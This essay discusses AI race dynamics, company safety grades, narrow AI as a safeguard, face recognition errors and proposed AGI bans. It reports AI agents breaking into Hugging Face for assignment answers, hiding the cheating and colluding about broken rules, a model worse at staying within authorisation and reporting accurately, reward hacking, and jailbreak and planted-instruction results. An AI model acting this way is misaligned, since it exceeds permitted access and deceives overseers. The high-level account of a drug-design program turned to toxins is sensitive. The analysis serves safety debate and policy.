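When groups decide independently whether to launch an AI, the chance that at least one goes ahead grows with the number of groups, even if none is selfish or unusually bad at judging risk. Suppose the true value of launching is −1, each group's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and a group launches if its estimate is positive. A single group then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one group does so is about 50 percent with four groups and 82 percent with ten.

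Groups that understand the problem can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how good an action should look before anyone takes it, assuming the true values of possible actions vary around zero with the same spread as the errors. The threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. A cruder solution is to let only one person decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. In the example above, that would bring the risk back down to 16 percent.

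The model fits AGI only partly. It assumes that errors are independent, but AI developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so they may all make the same mistake. It also assumes that the result is the same whoever acts, but a careful group would probably build a safer AI than a careless one. Fairly few groups could act first, because the largest AI models cost so much.

A critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Inventors often have to ignore sceptics, so following the majority has drawbacks too. But the case for waiting is much stronger when a mistake could be irreversible, as with AGI. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which the most pessimistic member of a group can block a beneficial agreement because it needs everyone's consent.

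### How the leading companies are doing

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned to pause development of the most powerful AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct. The grades are based on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, up to 3 June 2026. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans for preventing catastrophes from much more capable AI.

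| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The companies differ widely, but even the best did poorly in the category that matters most here. Some caution is necessary because several reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter AI rules, and because ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, so companies get better grades for publishing what they do. A company that did good safety work in secret would get a worse grade than it deserved, though outsiders would also have no reason to trust it.

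Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also withdrawn or weakened earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems came near certain danger thresholds. The reviewers described the changes as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute notes that some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The racing model predicts this kind of behaviour for teams that would like to be careful but don't want to lose.

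One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in July that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against this. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, explains that Astra was worse than the previous model at staying within what it was authorised to do and at reporting its actions accurately.

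Shelving a finished model is expensive, so doing it is better evidence of concern than a published promise. But a company also has an interest in not selling a product that deceives its customers. And cancelling a release doesn't protect people from a model that is dangerous during testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. The White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

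The evidence on Anthropic is also mixed. Anthropic concluded in a report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that conclusion in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

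Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders criticise it in this much detail, which few companies do. But if its models are safe mainly because of what they cannot yet do, the risk will grow as they become more capable unless the safeguards also improve.

In November, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatures show that many informed people distrust the company, but they don't measure how safe it is. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably didn't all object to the same things.

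There is less public evidence about DeepSeek, but some of it comes from direct tests. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of the company's models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted to distract them from their task.

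These models are now more than a year old, and the American government has an interest in making a Chinese competitor look bad. The tests also measured how easily people could misuse the models, not whether DeepSeek could keep control of a much more capable one. Still, a gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to explain by minor choices in the test. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so it cannot withdraw a model or monitor how everyone uses it.

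### Indifference and insufficient effort

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers and publish many of their methods, and OpenAI has given up a planned release. Nobody can be sure how sincere their leaders are, but the available evidence is consistent with a real effort that falls well short of what the danger requires. Commercial pressure seems to be part of the reason.

Mistral looks more like the careless group in the argument. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI has a safety framework, but it doesn't require the company to hold back a model that crosses one of its thresholds.

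DeepSeek is harder to judge. It has published no safety framework, and the reviewers thought its grade mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than its own efforts. They said much the same about Alibaba and Z.ai, although both disclose more. Leaving safety to the government could reflect indifference or a belief that the government should decide. Meta is somewhere in between, with a fairly detailed framework but a failing grade for existential safety.

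Too little effort at the careful groups could matter as much as indifference elsewhere. In the earlier example of four careful groups and one careless one, the risk was 14 percent if the first AI decided the outcome. If the careful groups are less careful than they think, and each has a 15 percent chance of building an unfriendly AI instead of 5 percent, the total rises to 22 percent. The four careful groups account for 12 percentage points of that and the careless one for 10.

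If the careful groups were also much better funded, they would be more likely to finish first. If the careless group had only a 5 percent chance of winning, the total risk would be about 17 percent, and more than 14 points of that would come from the careful groups. But some companies with poor safety records are well funded too. xAI has a failing safety grade and has trained some of the largest models in the world, so its chance of finishing first may be well above 5 percent.

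## Using narrow AI on purpose to lower the risk

Even a company that wants to be careful has to find out which precautions work, and it can test them on narrow systems at little expense. People have also suggested building narrow systems to defend against more general ones, or passing laws that allow AI tools but forbid AGI. These proposals use narrow AI deliberately, so they don't depend on the claim that practical work makes the field safer by itself.

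### Face recognition as a trial run

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the US National Science and Technology Council called machines with broad, human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. It argued that the best way to prepare for the long-term risks from such machines was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed. People who build aircraft, bridges and power plants know how to verify a design and make a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The council saw a major challenge in moving AI from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the unpredictable "open world". Baum (2016) argued the same month that people worried about superintelligence and people worried about existing AI could support some of the same measures.

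Face recognition has since become a well-documented example of that move going wrong. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. None was wrong about more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong about 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Guessing someone's sex is different from recognising them, but face recognition programs had gaps too. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 of these programs on about 18 million photographs, and many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some programs developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs were part of the cause.

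An average can hide a gap like this. Suppose a program wrongly matches 0.01 percent of pairs from one group and 0.1 percent from another, and 90 percent of the test pairs come from the first group. The average error rate is 0.019 percent, but the second group's rate is about five times that.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after a face recognition program matched a blurry image from a shop's security camera to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had only watched the video then picked Williams out of a set of photographs, and the police held him for about 30 hours. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. By early 2025 *The Washington Post* had found at least eight people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition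 match.

Rules on face recognition followed slowly. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using it in 2019. Under a settlement that Williams reached in 2024, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a match. The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, bans the police from using live face recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. It also bans companies from building face databases by copying photographs indiscriminately from the internet. The Act requires two competent people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But governments can waive this for the police and border guards if they consider it disproportionate, and that exception covers much of the work in which a wrong match does the most harm.

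### What carries over to general systems

Independent testing carries over well. NIST now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran the tests on DeepSeek's models. Breaking results down by group is also useful for language models, because testing only in English can make a model look much safer than it is. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied with less than 1 percent of harmful requests in English, but with 79 percent when they could try each one in several less common languages, such as Zulu.

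The arrests also showed that a human check can give little protection. The contractor who picked out Williams was supposed to confirm the computer's match but had no independent knowledge of the thief. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions by reading the agent's own summary has much the same problem.

Narrow systems also gave early warning of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program kept circling in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 percent more than human players. The same year, Dario Amodei and colleagues described similar risks in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, such as a cleaning robot closing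 its eyes because it is rewarded for seeing no mess.

A decade later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Researchers had understood the basic failure for years, partly because of the toy boat, but it still happened on a far larger scale. A correct and widely known lesson from narrow AI may not be enough to prevent an accident.

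The agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Testing face recognition doesn't prepare testers for this, because a face recognition program cannot notice that NIST is testing it and behave better during the test. NIST can therefore assume that the program will make the same kinds of mistakes in use. Each pair of photographs also has a right answer, but testers may not know what a right answer looks like if a general system proposes a new drug policy or a redesign of its own software.

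Another difference is the time available to correct mistakes. The settlement came more than four years after Williams's arrest, and Detroit could still change its rules because the harm, though serious, was limited. People cannot learn from a catastrophe this way if it kills them or leaves them without control.

Working on today's problems can also become a reason not to discuss later ones. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled watching four White House symposia on AI where researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues. The Future of Life Institute reports that one speaker, Oren Etzioni, thought there was ample time to deal with AGI later, though the institute adds that the near-term issues would matter for AGI too. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), President Obama told his national security team to worry more about near-term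 threats. That was sensible if general AI was at least 20 years away, but it left less time than expected to work on problems that narrow systems such as face recognition don't have.

### A narrow AI that hunts a hostile AGI

In early 2016 Yann LeCun posted an idea on Facebook that he labelled as not really serious, and Muehlhauser (2016) quotes it in full in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun pointed out that specialised programs already beat people at chess and recognise one face among millions. If somebody built a malevolent AGI, he wrote, engineers could build a narrow AI "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI". He argued that the narrow AI would win if both had the same computing power, because the AGI would have to use some of its computing power to take over the world.

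Muehlhauser ignored the proposal, since LeCun was joking, but objected to how it described the danger. Researchers worry less about a malevolent AI than about one that pursues some other goal and does harm as a side effect. But the joke contains a real argument. Yudkowsky says that capped AIs don't affect the outcome, but he makes an exception for any that could stop a dangerous one.

Suppose the AGI and the hunter each have 100 units of computing power. If the AGI spends 60 on taking over the world, it has 40 left to defend itself against the hunter's 100. But if it has already seized other people's data centres and has 1,000 units, it can match the hunter with a tenth of them. The argument therefore works best early on, when people may not yet know that there is an AGI to hunt.

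A bigger problem is that fighting an AGI isn't a narrow task. Chess programs win because both sides have to obey the rules of chess. An AGI could copy itself to other computers, pay people to help it, or persuade its owners that the hunter is faulty. A program that could anticipate all this would need to understand software, money and people, so it would be close to an AGI itself.

A narrow AI used to stop hostile AI agents would also have to tell them apart from harmless ones. If 10 million agents are running and one is hostile, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag about 10,000 agents, some of which might be running hospitals or power grids. Police searches of large face databases have the same problem, but an officer can check an alibi before making an arrest.

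Narrow defences are more promising when they protect one particular thing. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. This check works equally well whether a terrorist or an AI places the order. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that they had used protein-design programs to disguise 72 dangerous proteins in more than 70,000 ways, and that the screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. An attacker who kept trying would probably get one of those versions past the updated software within 23 orders, but by then it would have flagged about 22 others, and the attacker might have been reported to the police.

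### Proving that software is secure

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee. Engineers state a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own data", then write a mathematical proof that the property holds for every possible input. A proof checker, such as the one in Lean, confirms each step. Testing cannot do this, because even a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

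Formally verifying software used to take a lot of labour. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. If such work becomes routine, hostile AIs and human criminals will have fewer security holes to exploit.

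But Claude is a general-purpose model, so narrow AI did not make general AI unnecessary here. The narrow part is the proof checker, which is small enough for experts to inspect thoroughly, so they can accept a proof even if they don't trust the model that wrote it.

People still have to check that the property is the one they want. A program proven never to crash may still leak passwords, and no proof about software stops an attacker from tricking an employee. Aguirre hopes to extend the method to AI itself, for instance by proving that a person can always shut a system down. So far this is possible only for short programs and simple properties. Nobody has stated "this system will not harm humanity" precisely enough for a checker to use.

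### Aguirre's plan to allow tools and forbid AGI

Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to forbid AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Most other AI would stay on the market. AlphaGo was superb at Go but narrow, a small language model is general but weak, and a program that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do little else. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI". His plan is looser than a rule that permits only narrow AI, because it also allows a general and very capable system that only answers questions, as long as people can keep it under control.

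Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A victim could claim the full amount from any company involved, and in some cases executives would be personally liable. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or by guaranteeing that it was safe. Aguirre expects most companies to choose the safer designs.

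Limits on computing would reinforce this. No model could use more than 10²⁷ calculations in total or run faster than 10²⁰ calculations a second. At that speed, a developer would reach the total in about 116 days. When Aguirre proposed the limit on total calculations in March 2025, no existing model had needed that many. GPT-6 Astra has since used about 9.4 × 10²⁶, which is about 6 percent below the limit.

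So a company could have built nearly every current model under this plan's limits, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Aguirre intended the limits mainly to prevent runaway superintelligence, and concedes that they probably wouldn't stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. The plan relies on liability law for that, which makes people pay after the harm is done. This is a weak deterrent for a group that doubts there will be a catastrophe or couldn't afford to pay for one.

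Aguirre's case that people would "lose surprisingly little" is stronger. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, and biologists with good tools could do much of what people hope AGI will do, though more slowly. But he admits that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to increase the others, and that a general, highly capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Developers have already shown this by turning chatbots into agents.

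### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill with similar aims and harsher penalties, which has not become law. Its definition of superintelligence seems to have changed before it was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks. Both versions also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

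The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. OCR and face recognition programs use far less computing, so the pause would not apply to them. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

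A third part of the bill bans "precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include the ability to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, to deceive humans or to modify one's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that a single trait is enough for a ban, and that the first of the six is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models could automate research and hack into computers. By their own account, the bill would outlaw models that millions of people use. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and according to Reason the criminal penalties also cover recklessness.

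Sanders might not mind, since he wants a pause on the leading models anyway. But unlike a pause, the ban on precursors seems to be permanent, so it is unclear how a company could get a charter for a model that speeds up AI research. The sponsors' summary suggests that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but nobody knows how to remove an ability reliably from a large language model without damaging its other abilities.

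A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would delay medical and scientific progress (ITIF, 2026). That delay would be a real cost, but Castro doesn't compare it in his statement with the risk the bill is meant to prevent. The scientist Gary Marcus opposes a permanent ban by one country alone (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He is harder to dismiss because he favours an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

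### Where a law could draw the line

A legislator who wants to permit narrow AI and forbid AGI needs a criterion that inspectors can check. Each obvious criterion permits some AGI or forbids some narrow AI.

| Test in the law | What could slip through | What it could catch by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The product's purpose | A general model sold as an invoice reader | A harmless hobby project that calls itself AGI |
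| Computing used in training | DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations | A very large model that only forecasts weather |
| Abilities | A model that hides an ability, or one that testers never think to look for | A poker program, because it deceives people by bluffing |

DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the computing that would trigger the American bill's pause, yet DeepSeek built R1 on it. A lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-V3, but it would also cover more ordinary research. The ban on AI that speeds up AI research is also hard to confine to general systems, because engineers have for years automated part of that research with simple programs that choose a network's size and learning rate.

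The problem is worse when developers adapt general models to narrow tasks. The best document reader in Alibaba's tests began as a small general-purpose model, and Aguirre expects that under a computing limit developers would often use half the permitted computation for general training and half for a speciality. Developers can also connect many permitted systems, as in Drexler's plan for AI services, until the collection is as capable as the AGI that the law forbids. Aguirre accepts such collections if people can understand and control them. An inspector would then have to judge the whole collection, which its owner might change every week.

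Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, avoid the distinction between narrow and general AI. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. This describes what people fear better than "general" does, and it excludes systems such as weather forecasting models. However, the definition is hard to apply in advance, because the surest way to find out whether a system can be stopped is to try to stop it.

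### Narrow systems that could cause a catastrophe

A law that permitted every narrow system would also permit some of the most dangerous ones. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs only a model with powerful biological abilities. On this view, the first large-scale AI disasters may well come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

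Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company had a program that designed molecules and scored them, adding points for a useful effect on the body and subtracting them for toxicity. In an experiment published in 2022, they changed the program to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and many that it predicted to be more toxic than VX. The program couldn't hold a conversation or pursue a plan, and it took very little work to make it design poisons instead of medicines.

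In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo, a model trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its original training data, but a less careful group could add them.

Causing a catastrophe would take more than these results. Urbina's team didn't make any of the molecules, and a predicted poison may be impossible to manufacture or may not be very toxic. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid poisoning himself and spread the product. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that language models mainly increase the number of people who could cause harm, by guiding them through such steps, while specialised design tools increase the amount of harm experts could do. If he is right, banning general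 systems would stop many amateurs but leave the most skilled attackers with their best tools.

Aguirre partly accepts this, and says an expert virology system should face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. The American bill's ban on help with weapons design would presumably cover such a system too. But a law with such exceptions permits AI based on how much harm regulators think it can do, rather than on whether it is narrow. Transformer agrees that losing control of AI is a danger specific to AGI, so allowing only narrow systems would reduce the risk from misalignment more than the risk from misuse.

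### Enforcing a ban on a single defector

A ban that most developers obey can increase the risk. In the earlier example with four careful groups and one careless one, losing two of the careful groups raised the risk from 14 to 20 percent. This is the best reason to take Marcus's objection seriously. An American ban would bind American companies, while projects in other countries could continue. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but it would stop American work before any agreement existed.

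Aguirre thinks a handful of companies could make a worldwide limit enforceable. One company makes the machines that print advanced chips, and another manufactures most of the chips. Each chip could carry a secret key and work only with a regularly renewed licence, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its response to a signal. If the response arrives within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

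These controls would work well against a group that needed 100,000 new chips, but less well against one that already owned a few thousand, unless it agreed to install them. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips. Those chips could reach the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about six months. They would need roughly 3 megawatts of electricity, which an ordinary industrial building could supply. A group that started from a published model would need far less computation.

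A defector will also need less computing as methods improve. If the amount needed halves every nine months, as it did for image recognition, abilities that take 10²⁷ calculations today will take about 10²⁵ in five years, so DeepSeek's old machines could produce them in six months. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit by 60 percent every year.
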